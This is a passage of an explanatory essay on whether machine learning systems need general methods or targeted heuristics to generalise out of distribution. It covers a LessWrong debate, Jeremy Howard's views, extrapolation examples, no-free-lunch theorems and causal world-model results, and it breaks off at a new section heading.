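# Whether out-of-distribution generalisation needs general methods or targeted heuristics

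## What the disagreement is about

People train machine learning systems on examples and then use them on new cases. Many of these cases resemble the training examples, but others are of a kind that appeared very rarely or never in the training data. Researchers call these out-of-distribution (OOD) cases. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a translation system trained on United Nations documents. A plumbing manual would be OOD for this system, while a new UN document would be in-distribution. Systems often do much worse on OOD cases, and researchers disagree about what it would take to change that.

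In March 2026, two commenters on the forum LessWrong argued about this question under a post collecting remarks by Jeremy Howard, an early developer of language models who doubts that such models can work well outside their training data. The more hopeful commenter gave the example of a guest learning a new game at a board game night. This is technically out-of-distribution (OOD) learning, but the guest already knows what dice, boards and pieces are, and mostly fits familiar things into a slightly new combination. The commenter granted that OOD generalisation is a hard open problem, but added that although the OOD space is very large, most of it interests nobody, "so that narrows it down quite a lot".

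The other commenter, a sceptic, answered that a new board game is hardly OOD. *Baba Is You*, a video game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around, would be a better test, because old skills carry over to it but not in a straightforward way. The sceptic also argued that not caring about the uninteresting part of the space does not make the problem easier. Someone looking for the one right hypothesis among 1,000 does not care about the other 999, but that does not help them find it. If the idea was to extrapolate only to the few nearby regions that matter, it sounded to the sceptic like a search for "specialized hacks", which they did not expect to work in general or to take a system far.

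The disagreement is about two questions. The first is how far targeted heuristics can take a system compared with general methods. Targeted heuristics are rules, features, data transformations, architectures or control procedures built for one domain or one kind of shift, while general methods are not built for any particular domain. The second question is whether it is easier to pick the right hypothesis when only a small part of the out-of-distribution (OOD) space, the target region, matters.

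The answer to one question need not determine the answer to the other. Someone might think that a small target region helps a great deal, but that only a general method can take advantage of it. Someone else might think that ignoring the rest of the space doesn't help, and still expect targeted heuristics to achieve a lot, simply because AI companies employ many people to find and fill gaps.

### One curve and its continuations

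A small example is enough to introduce the basic concepts. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, used it to test several kinds of model. A learner sees points on the curve y = sin(x) for x between −π and π, and later has to give y for x between π and 3π. The training distribution is the range of cases from which the points came, with their frequencies: here, x-values inside the interval and none outside it. A hypothesis is one candidate rule that turns x into y and fits the points. The sine function is one such rule. Another is the polynomial

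x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880,

which is the start of the sine's Taylor series. Between −π and π the two are never more than 0.007 apart. At 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 12. At 3π the sine is 0 again and the polynomial is close to 800.

If the points carry noise, they may not be enough to tell the two rules apart. Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit on this. Let n be the number of points, ε the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the two curves on the interval, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Then for any procedure that looks only at the interval, there is at least one of the two curves that it identifies correctly with a probability of no more than

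Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the gap is a fiftieth of the noise, 100 points give at best 54%, barely better than a coin toss, and 10,000 points give 84%. The limit covers cross-validation and every other test on data held back from the same interval.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another that fits the data equally well, and it determines nearly everything the learner predicts outside the interval. Aguilar and colleagues trained two neural networks of the same design on noiseless points. The network that received x itself had an average error of 0.3% of the sine's average size inside the interval and 155.9% outside, so always predicting zero would have done better there. The other network received sin(x) and cos(x) instead, and its error was 0.3% both inside and outside. As x grows, the pair (sin x, cos x) keeps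 going round the same circle, so every x beyond π lands on a part of it that the training points already covered. These features help only because the true curve repeats. If the polynomial had been the true curve, the same predictions would have been off by 99.8%.

A learner has some inductive bias even where nobody thought about it. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and a straight line above it, so they can produce only functions made of straight pieces. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) fitted small ReLU networks to the curve x². Going from 5 training points to 150 cut the error inside the training interval from 0.399 to 0.052, because the network could better place the corners where the pieces meet. Outside the interval, the last straight piece continues forever while x² bends away from it, and more training points from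 the same interval don't correct this.

Howard also used the picture of a fitted curve, and spoke of curves that shoot off in wild directions beyond the data. This is true of the polynomial, but not always of neural networks. *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously in High Dimensions* reports that, with high-dimensional inputs, predictions drift towards a constant as the inputs become less like the training data. This constant is often close to the best single guess one could make without seeing the input, which may still be wrong, but less wildly.

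### Kinds of shift, and spurious features

A distribution shift is a change between the cases in training and the cases in use. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) work with two main kinds in *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*. In a covariate shift, the inputs change. For example, a learner trained on points from a sine curve with x up to π might then meet points from the same curve with x beyond π. In a concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes, so the same x now goes with a different y. This could happen if somebody recalibrated the measuring instrument between training and use, and then even a learner that had found the sine exactly would go wrong.

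Liu and colleagues define the OOD problem as one where the developer does not know the test distribution during training. If the developer has a sample from it, with or without the right answers, they call this domain adaptation and treat it as a special case. The hopeful commenter's remark leans towards this case, because a developer who can say which parts of the space matter knows something about the test distribution, though perhaps not much.

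Shifts also expose spurious features, which predict the answer in the training data but not after the shift. Suppose whoever plotted the points on the curve happened to use red ink for positive values of y and blue for negative ones. Colour then predicts the sign of y perfectly. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), ordinary training that minimises the average error on the pooled training data, does nothing to exclude colour; Liu and colleagues describe such training as greedily taking in every correlation. If the colours are later swapped, predictions that rely on colour fail. Under severe shifts, they note, models trained this way have often done worse than random guessing.

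### Outside of what?

The sceptic on LessWrong also pointed out that what counts as "outside" a training distribution depends on the larger set being considered, as with the complement of a set in mathematics. Within the range from −4 to 4, only two short strips lie outside the training interval, but on the whole number line nearly everything does. The claim that language models fail outside their distribution is modest if the larger set is a slightly wider neighbourhood of their training text, but sweeping if it is every intellectual task that people care about.

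Both commenters agreed that there is no sharp boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) illustrates this with images whose brightness changes step by step. At one step, a classifier has lost about 13% of its accuracy but still gets more than 80% of the images right. Any threshold for calling such images OOD would be arbitrary. The rarity of individual points doesn't determine whether data is OOD either. If every x in a test set is at the exact middle of the training interval, the distribution has changed even though no single point is unusual.

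People also differ over which distribution they mean. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), in most work on detecting OOD inputs the word refers to labels, so a picture counts as OOD if it shows a class missing from the training data; for a game-playing system it should refer to the inputs. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, distinguish four types of OOD data (transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions) and warn that progress on OOD data may hold only in limited cases without people realising it.

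Interpolation and extrapolation can be defined geometrically, but with many input variables the definition makes nearly every new case extrapolation. With one variable, a new point between the training points is interpolation and a point beyond them is extrapolation. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the usual extension to many variables, which counts a new case as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training data, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the training points. A point is outside the hull if it goes further than every training point in at least one direction, and more dimensions mean more directions in which that can happen.

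"Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" cites a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands inside the convex hull of the training points tends to 1 if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d training points and to 0 if there are fewer. At d = 100 that threshold is about 11 trillion points, and even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions.

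Test cases also fall outside the hull of the training data when they are represented by a network's internal features, once enough features are considered. Balestriero and colleagues checked this with the features that a pretrained image network computes for photographs. With 10 of the 512 features, 90% of the ImageNet test photographs fell inside the hull of the training photographs. With 20 features it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Since image networks classify such photographs well, the researchers conclude that being outside the hull is a poor predictor of whether a model will succeed.

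Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the facts about high dimensions but not the conclusion that networks always extrapolate. The networks in this study classified handwritten digits and small photographs, and their last hidden layer had 128 units. Bonnasse-Gahot found that eight numbers, sometimes four, could replace those 128 activations with almost no loss of accuracy, and that the great majority of test images lay inside the hull in this compressed space. Even there, being inside the hull was a poor predictor of accuracy, and closeness to training examples was a better one. These are simple networks and the finding may not carry over to large language models, but it seems right that whether a case counts as outside the training data depends on how one describes it. In the sine curve example, 2π is outside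 the training data in terms of x but inside it in terms of sin(x) and cos(x). Generalising may be mostly a matter of finding a description in which the new cases are close to the old ones.

### Heuristics that people supply and heuristics that models learn

People in this dispute often confuse two kinds of heuristic. Developers or users supply the first kind, such as the sine and cosine inputs, which somebody added because they suspected a repeating curve. They can supply a heuristic even after training. When Aguilar and colleagues gave the raw x to TabPFN, a pretrained model for data in tables, its error outside the interval was 226.2%. When they gave it the sine and cosine columns, the error was 0.1%, with no change to its weights. Rocha and colleagues go further and hold that every known repair for OOD failure depends on a person having worked out the right structure beforehand and built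 it in, and that the repair works only where that person was right.

Models learn other heuristics in training that nobody intended them to learn. The rule about red and blue ink would be one. TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, may have learned a more reasonable one. Its training data presumably contained many series that repeat, and it continued the raw sine curve with an error of only 8.9%. But when the points came from the polynomial, TimesFM still continued them as a sine wave, with an error of 99.8%.

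The sceptic's "specialized hacks" are supplied heuristics, which a developer goes looking for. Howard's complaint is mostly about heuristics that language models have learned by themselves, so an argument against one kind is not an argument against the other. How far supplied heuristics generalise depends on how well people can foresee the target region and how much work they are willing to do. Learned heuristics depend on what training happens to produce and whether a great many narrow rules can amount to a broad ability.

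Where a rule comes from also doesn't determine how broadly it applies. ERM is a general method, but in the example with the pens the model learns a very narrow rule from it. Sine and cosine features are highly targeted, yet they allow plain linear regression to recover the sine curve with an error of 0.0% outside the interval.

### What "far" could mean

The sceptic used "in general" and "far" together, but generalising across many kinds of curve is different from generalising far beyond the training data. The sine and cosine features let a model extrapolate any distance along the x-axis, but only if the curve repeats.

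One way to measure "far" is distance from the training data, but that distance depends on how the data are described. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) found that models did remarkably well on chemical and structural groups absent from their training data. But when the materials' representations were examined, many of those test sets lay within the region that the training data already covered, so a group's absence from the training data is weak evidence that it is far away. Only a handful of test sets lay outside that region, and on those, scaling did not improve performance as it usually does.

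Another way to judge distance is by loss of accuracy, so that a case counts as far when the model fails on it. This is common but nearly circular. *Can machines learn density functionals?* (2025), a review of machine learning in quantum chemistry, acknowledges that a task can be classed as interpolation or extrapolation only after someone has applied the model, and that it counts as interpolation wherever the predictions are accurate. Another commenter under the LessWrong post objected to the same reasoning about language models. One can say after any failure that the input must have been out of distribution, but this explains nothing unless someone could have predicted the failure. A third participant suggested starting with tasks that are only just OOD, such as letter puzzles over a slightly altered alphabet, which at least lets the tester decide beforehand how large the shift is.

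Another measure is breadth, the number of different target regions that a system can handle without somebody building something new for each. It is probably the most important measure for the question about general methods, because hardly anyone doubts that a developer who knows the target region can often build a system that handles it. It is also the hardest to apply, because a tester needs to know roughly what the training data contained and has to count the human work that went into the harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a language model). One of the LessWrong commenters built a small private test with unfamiliar tools and found that nearly all the differences in score came from the harness rather than the model. This is one person's unpublished result, but if it is at all typical, a high score on an unfamiliar task could be evidence for either side, depending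 on who wrote the harness and how much they knew about the task at the time.

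## The case that only general methods reach far

Many AI researchers share the LessWrong sceptic's doubt that "specialized hacks" will take a system far, but they disagree about what the general method is. Some think it already exists. They would train one large model on as much varied data as possible, and they expect its generality to come from the data. Others think that present language models lack something people have, and that generality will have to come from a new learning algorithm that nobody has invented yet.

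### Training on everything

In *Just Ask for Generalization*, Jang (2021), a robotics researcher, argues that large amounts of diverse data matter more to generalisation than clever model biases, so how well a model generalises depends on how fast one can feed it such data. He recommends choosing a training method that can absorb enormous datasets, which for him means supervised learning, or training on examples with the answers attached. He also recommends training on many related tasks, not just the target task, and attaching a description to each, preferably in ordinary language, so that one can later ask for a task that wasn't in the training data.

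One of Jang's examples is the Decision Transformer, a model that learns to imitate both good and bad players. Its input includes the score each player went on to achieve, so the user can get good play by asking for the moves that go with a high score.

Another is D-REX, a method for learning from a mediocre demonstrator. It adds varying amounts of noise to the demonstrator's actions and trains a model to rank pairs of attempts, on the assumption that more noise makes the result worse. The model then correctly ranks attempts that are better than any it saw in training, so it does extrapolate. But it works because somebody noticed that noise usually makes behaviour worse, which is a targeted heuristic. Jang's recipe mostly moves human insight from the model into the data.

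The historical argument for general methods comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards). In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looks back over 70 years of AI research and finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the domain into their systems, which was satisfying and helped at first, but then progress levelled off. Meanwhile, computation kept getting cheaper, and eventually systems that used search or learning on a much larger scale overtook the hand-built ones. Sutton concludes that general methods that make use of growing computation win in the end by a large margin.

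People commonly read the essay as an argument for bigger models and more data, but it is also about the long run. Sutton grants that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, so the essay isn't a reason for a developer who needs a working system next year to avoid hacks. The general methods that won also had some knowledge built in. Sutton notes that the image networks of the time still used convolution, which makes a network treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture.

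### What language models may lack

Jeremy Howard is sceptical about broad training, although he helped to show that it works. In 2018 he published ULMFiT, an early language model. Howard (2026), in the interview *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, recalls training it overnight on Wikipedia, then for about an hour on film reviews, and finally for a few minutes on telling positive reviews from negative ones. The model beat highly specialised models on which people had written PhDs. He had expected something like this, because he thought that predicting text well should force a model to build a hierarchy of abstractions. For example, predicting the next word about a president's veto requires knowing who the president was, and also that presidents, leaders and groups of people exist.

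Howard now argues that these abstractions fail at the edge of the data. Language models are good at the kind of creativity that combines known things in new ways, and because their training data cover so much, nobody knows yet how far this can go. But he says they can't move outside the distribution, or at least not well. He attributes this to the type of mathematical model they are, which is why he compares them to a fitted curve. He also says he sees this several times a day in his own research, when a model goes from being very clever to not understanding the most basic premises.

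Howard's best-known example is a C compiler that Anthropic's model Claude wrote in Rust. Anthropic presented it as independent work because Claude had no access to other compilers' source code while writing it. Howard answered that Claude's training data contained many copies of Chris Lattner's widely used compiler, so writing another in Rust was a matter of translating style. Lattner told him that Claude's compiler even repeated a design choice that nobody else had made and that Lattner now considers a mistake. The interviewer, Tim Scarfe, objected that Claude also had a large set of tests and could keep correcting itself against them. Howard replied that it didn't need to, because plenty of existing software already passed those tests.

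The repeated mistake is good evidence that some of the design came from Lattner's code, but it doesn't show how much. Howard's daily experience is harder to interpret. Someone doing new research has a lot of information about the problem that the model was never given, such as which approaches have already failed and why. Without it, a model might give a stupid answer even if it could reason well outside its training data.

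Sutton also belongs to the new-method camp, despite how people have read his essay. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that language models use massive computation, but pointed out that they are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Jang advises nearly the opposite. He prefers supervised learning because reinforcement learning absorbs varied data so slowly. Measuring a robot's success rate on a single task to within a couple of per cent can take thousands of trials, and a general-purpose robot would have millions of tasks.

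Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that current models generalise dramatically worse than people. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives a reason why models might score highly despite this. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can get a system to any level of skill at a task they know in advance, so skill alone doesn't show generality. Chollet proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to do this.

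Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, argues that over thousands of years people invented language, mathematics, science and the modern economy without any new training data from outside. He doesn't think "extrapolation" is the right word for this, since nothing in the experience of people 30,000 years ago extrapolates to microchips. People built the new things step by step. This seems right, but it may be weaker evidence about the brain's learning algorithm than it first appears. Large groups did this work together, by running experiments and passing on what they found, which is a way of producing new data. It's possible that language models' learning method is fine and that they have too few opportunities to do the same.

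### Why hacks might run out

Both camps can use the argument that a hack contains only what its author knew. If a developer expects fog and adds artificial fog to the training photographs, training then favours hypotheses that work in fog. It doesn't particularly favour ones that work with a scratched lens, unless scratches look like fog. Likewise, the sine and cosine features help only if the curve repeats. If the world contains many more kinds of shift than developers can foresee, a system made of hacks will keep encountering shifts that nobody prepared it for.

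I would be too quick, though, to conclude that hacks can't work.

Developers can also add a fix after each failure, so the argument is much weaker against a company that keeps doing this than against a fixed set of rules. The argument is strongest where even the first failure is very harmful, or where every new case is different. General methods also have inductive biases, and the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a learner that is best on every possible problem.

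Advocates of broad training also argue that it selects for general abilities. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 different tasks. A shortcut that works on one of them reduces the error on a thousandth of the training data, while the ability to keep track of several quantities at once, or to notice a contradiction, reduces it on hundreds of tasks. This should hold even if the developers have only a rough idea of what their tasks teach. General abilities also help a model fill gaps in its knowledge. If it misremembers how a programming function works, its code will fail, and if it is good at finding errors it can work out the right usage. However, a large model may have room for all 1,000 shortcuts, so the argument holds only if the tasks are so varied that storing a separate shortcut for each one takes more capacity than learning what they have in common.

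### What a robust agent has to know

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that any agent that does well under a sufficiently large set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, however its developers trained it. A causal model is a network of variables with an arrow from each cause to its effects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. Unlike a table of correlations, it also gives the right probabilities after somebody interferes with one of the variables.

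The agent in the theorem makes a single decision and receives a payoff. Its regret is the best possible policy's expected payoff minus its own. The shifts are local interventions, which fix a variable at some value or change it by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables. They also include mixtures, which apply one intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent knows which shift has happened but can't retrain. Knowing the shift makes its job easier, so an agent that isn't told the shift needs at least the same knowledge.

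Richens and Everitt make two further assumptions. The first is that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its payoff. This is true of classifying a photograph but not of steering a car, though they expect the result to extend to cases like steering. The second is that the best decision depends on the environment, because otherwise the agent could always do the same thing without knowing anything.

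The idea of the proof is to watch for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Take a gardener who decides from indoors whether to water the garden. Watering dry soil is worth 1, watering wet soil costs 1, and doing nothing is worth 0. A neighbour may put up a cover that keeps the rain off. Let p be the chance that the soil is dry under the cover. Watering is then worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. In another intervention the neighbour soaks the soil, and watering is worth −1. If the cover goes up with probability q and the soaking happens otherwise, watering is worth

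q(2p − 1) − (1 − q) = 2pq − 1.

This is zero when q = 1/(2p), so somebody who offers the gardener different values of q and sees the decision flip at 0.625 can work out that p is 0.8. The gardener never stated this number but needed it to make the best decisions.

The same procedure gives the chance of dry soil when rain is certain. If that chance is 0.1 rather than 0.8, rain must affect the soil. With more variables, the procedure starts at the payoff and follows the arrows backwards. Richens and Everitt show that in almost all environments this recovers every variable that influences the payoff, and all the arrows and probabilities among them. The exceptions need finely tuned numbers, for example ones that make a variable change how much the payoff varies but never its average.

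Real agents make mistakes, which make the flip point less precise. If the gardener may lose up to 0.05 by a wrong choice, the flip can come anywhere between about 0.59 and 0.66, and the observer learns only that p is between 0.76 and 0.84. In general, when regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret, and the observer may miss very weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find policies with low regret.

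This means that more data isn't always enough. Suppose a learner has unlimited records of a disease and a symptom, all from one hospital. Correlations alone generally don't reveal whether the disease causes the symptom or the other way round. The direction matters on a new ward where everyone takes a drug that suppresses the symptom. If the disease causes the symptom, a patient there without the symptom may still be ill. Richens and Everitt conclude that a learner can't guarantee good decisions under all such shifts unless its data, or some further assumption, settle the direction of cause. More records from the same hospital don't help, but records from wards where something has changed can, even without diagnoses. The theorem is therefore a reason to collect varied data rather than just more data.

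The theorem does not prove that hacks fail. It assumes an agent that is robust to every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, and an agent that faces only some of them needs only part of the causal model. Richens and Everitt expect this too, but they don't work out how much of the model each range of shifts requires, something that a person with a small target region would want to know. The theorem also concerns the information in a policy, not its form, so if developers somehow wrote enough separate rules to cover every shift, those rules together would contain the causal model too.

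The theorem also leaves out some of the shifts that interest the sceptic most. Changing the set of variables doesn't count as an intervention, so the theorem doesn't cover a game like *Baba Is You*, in which a player has to discover that the rules are objects on the board. Even where a causal model is necessary, a given training method isn't guaranteed to find it.

### From new surroundings to new goals

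The follow-up by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent sees the current state, and each action leads to the next state with some fixed probability. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth n is the length of the longest one. The agent may fail more often than the best possible agent, but only by a fraction δ. Richens and colleagues prove that from such an agent's choices one can recover each probability P with an error of at most

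√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an action works half the time and the agent has δ = 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.25 at depth 10, 0.07 at depth 100 and 0.02 at depth 1,000. So an agent that can pursue long sequences of goals must know its environment accurately, even if it fails fairly often.

The proof again uses the point at which an agent's choice changes. Imagine a robot that must pull a lever 100 times and can choose between two goals, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. A competent robot picks the likelier goal, so if it switches at a k of about 70, the lever must work about 70% of the time. Richens and colleagues show that this method fails for agents that care only about the next step, because such an agent can act perfectly without its choices providing any information about the probabilities.

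They also tried the method on agents that break the theorem's assumptions, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Although the agents failed completely at some goals, the recovered model was accurate as long as they did well on average, and it improved with depth at about the rate in the formula. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that can't see the whole state. It also requires less generality from the agent, because goals with only two alternative sequences are enough.

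In both papers, a "general" agent can handle many goals in a single environment, and its policy contains a model of only that environment. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new surroundings takes strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals. For example, an agent that doesn't know which of two simultaneous events causes the other can still plan perfectly until somebody interferes with one of them.

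Both camps can find support in the work of Richens and colleagues, who suggest that training on varied tasks may push models to learn how the world works. This could explain why large models can do things nobody trained them to do. But Richens and colleagues also conclude that where an agent can't learn an accurate model in advance, it will have to keep learning while it acts, which is much the same as what Sutton calls for.

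### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics allows a fairly direct comparison between specialised and general systems, because both have attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six problems for school students. In 2024, Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem in 19 seconds, but AlphaProof took up to three days on others, far longer than the two sessions of four and a half hours that students get.

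A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems of the 2025 contest and scored 35 points, just enough for gold. They read the problems in English, so nobody had to translate them, and wrote ordinary proofs in hours, within the students' time limits. This is better evidence that general systems had caught up than the seven-point difference in scores, which means little because the two contests had different problems.

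This comparison seems to support *The Bitter Lesson* only in part. AlphaProof worked in a narrow domain, but its method was search and learning, as Sutton recommends. It learned by attempting millions of problems rather than relying on hand-written tricks, and during the contest it kept training on variations of the problem in front of it. Google DeepMind gave its general model targeted help: a selected set of good solutions and some hints on how to approach Olympiad problems. The comparison shows that a system can do well at this kind of mathematics without a formal language built around it. It shows much less about whether targeted help is useful, since both years' systems had some.

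Open research problems should be a harder test of whether a system can generalise beyond its training data than new Olympiad problems, because those resemble older ones. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and by early 2026 language models had helped to solve several. Howard says mathematicians have told him that these solutions contain no sparks of insight, and that the models succeeded on problems that can be solved using "very closely related things that humans have already figured out". He makes clear that this is second-hand, and he knows computer science much better than mathematics.

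People have sometimes been confused about what counts as a solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists them, replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. Such a literature search is useful, but proving something new by combining known results is a bigger achievement, and coming up with a new method is bigger still.

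Even if Howard is right that the training data contained all the ingredients of those early solutions, people can disagree about his conclusion that the models were still working inside that data. Others could reply that people also do most mathematics by combining known ingredients, and that a combination nobody had found before is a new result by any ordinary standard. Checking a proof in Lean can't settle this, because it shows that the proof is correct, not where the idea came from. Specialists have to compare the proof with earlier work and judge how large the step was. Howard's claim is about the problems solved by the time he spoke, and a proof by a later model that used a method with no close precedent would count heavily against it.

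## The case for targeted heuristics

Defenders of targeted heuristics start from the fact that no learner can extrapolate without an inductive bias. Someone who knows the domain is usually best placed to choose a bias that fits the shifts that will actually occur. An engineer who knows that a signal comes from a turning wheel has good reason to supply sine and cosine features, and that reason holds however many times the wheel turns. Developers can also build in similar knowledge by adding altered copies of the training images or by choosing an architecture whose structure matches the task's.

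On this view, a "hack" is just a bias that someone chose for a particular distribution shift. A general method also has a bias, but since nobody chose it for that shift, it may fit only by luck.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

The best-known theoretical support for this view comes from the no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, restates his original result about learning from examples. A target function gives the right answer for each input in a finite set. A learning algorithm sees the answers for some inputs and predicts the rest. Its off-training-set error is the share of these predictions that are wrong. Wolpert proved that every algorithm has the same expected off-training-set error when averaged over all possible target functions with equal weight. With two possible answers, and all mistakes counting equally, that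 error is 1/2.

Suppose there are three inputs, A, B and C, and the answer for each is 0 or 1, which makes eight possible target functions. In the training data, A and B both have the answer 1. Two of the eight functions fit this, one with the answer 0 for C and one with the answer 1, so whichever answer a learner predicts for C, it is right for one function and wrong for the other. The same happens for the other three ways of labelling A and B, so every learner is right about C for exactly four of the eight functions.

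The result covers perverse learners as well as sensible ones. Cross-validation chooses among several algorithms by testing them on held-out data and keeping the best. Wolpert imagines a second scientist who keeps the worst, and this scientist's wins add up to the same total size as those of the scientist who keeps the best.

Wolpert doesn't believe that all target functions are equally likely, and uses the equal weights only as a tool. He draws his main lesson from a more general formula, which for the expected error amounts to

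expected error = Σ P(h | d) · P(f | d) · E(f, h),

where the sum runs over all hypotheses h and all target functions f. P(h | d) is the probability that the learner settles on h after seeing the data d, P(f | d) is the probability that f is the true function given the same data, and E(f, h) is the error of h when f is true. The first factor describes only the learner and the second only the world, so performance depends on how well the two are aligned. If C has the answer 1 in 90% of the worlds where A and B do, then predicting 1 gives an error of 10% and predicting 0 gives 90%.

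Wolpert agrees that real-world problems may not be uniformly distributed, but anyone who uses this to answer his no-free-lunch theorems still has to explain why the departure from uniformity favours their algorithm. Defenders of targeted heuristics think they can often do so, because they can identify the specific feature of the problem that their heuristic exploits.

The theorem shows only that a bias helps to the extent that it matches the world, so information about the world is valuable wherever it comes from. Hand-built rules get no advantage as such, since sine and cosine features also do no better than guessing when averaged over all possible functions.

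### Could one bias serve for everything?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems share so much structure that one bias, a preference for simple answers, can serve for most of them. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Almost all possible strings look like noise, and no more than about one in 500,000 has a program even 20 bits shorter than the string itself. An average over all target functions is therefore nearly an average over noise, in which there is nothing to learn. By contrast, trained networks can compress the labels of real datasets far below the size that random labels would need.

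Goldblum and colleagues tested whether a bias built for one domain would work in others. They took tabular data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, and turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column. Then they trained a convolutional network, which is designed for photographs, to classify these pictures. This design suits data in which neighbouring pixels are related. These pixels were not, but the network still did well. A mathematical bound based on how far the trained network can be compressed accounted for nearly all of its performance.

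Language models have also shown a bias towards simplicity in experiments. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences as the formulas that generate them became longer, and larger versions had a stronger bias towards simple sequences. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights were more likely to produce simple sequences than complex ones.

Goldblum and colleagues also doubt that a person needs to choose the learner for each problem. Suppose a program picks the best of 100 million models by testing them on 20,000 held-back examples. There is a more than 99% probability that the chosen model's error on further test cases will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the held-back examples. This result assumes that the further cases come from the same distribution as the held-back examples. Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish the problems in the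 no-free-lunch theorems from failures on out-of-distribution cases.

A preference for simplicity may not be enough to choose between a sine curve and a polynomial that fit the same data. Both have short programs, and which program is shorter depends on the programming language, such as whether it has a built-in sine function. The choice of language hardly matters over a large dataset, but when two short rules agree on all the data, it can determine which one is chosen.

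Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, reply that giving every target function the same weight is not neutral, because it assumes that the answers for A and B carry no information about C, however many such answers one collects. It would be surprising if any algorithm could learn under that assumption, and they think Wolpert has to justify it.

They also argue that the theorem treats a learning algorithm as something that takes only data, while many standard algorithms take data and a set of candidate hypotheses. ERM is an example, since the user supplies the set from which it picks. If the set has N members and there are n training examples, the expected error of ERM's choice exceeds that of the best member by at most

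√( ln N / 2n ).

With 10,000 training examples and 1,000 hypotheses, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the hypothesis with the fewest training errors, has an expected error at most 1.9 percentage points above that of the best hypothesis in the set, provided the test data come from the same distribution. With a million hypotheses, the bound is only 2.6 points. An algorithm that picked the hypothesis with the most training errors would approach the worst one in the set at the same rate. So there is a good reason to prefer ERM, but it is relative to the set, and ERM won't find a good rule if the set doesn't contain one. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) also allows this relative justification but holds that no set of hypotheses has an absolute one.

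Sterkenburg and Grünwald connect this to an old problem in philosophy. David Hume thought that every inference from past to future relies on a single assumption, that nature is uniform. Elliott Sober answered that every such inference needs some assumption, but different inferences can need different ones. For example, a baker who expects the dough to rise relies on facts about yeast. Sober's view fits the case for targeted heuristics because it makes local knowledge the normal basis for prediction. That knowledge still needs justification, since the baker's beliefs about yeast rest on earlier inferences with their own assumptions.

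The guarantee for ERM also requires that training and test cases come independently from one distribution, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that the guarantee can't be extended much further. Neither reply therefore shows that a general bias will extrapolate. The replies do show that the no-free-lunch theorems can't be used to prove that each domain needs its own learner, because one bias might suit all the domains people care about. A targeted heuristic has a practical advantage that the theorems don't cover. Its assumption is explicit, so someone can check it, for example by measuring whether the wheel turns at a constant speed. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that in deep learning it is hard to separate the method from the set of hypotheses, so there is often no clear assumption to check.

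### When ignoring information helps

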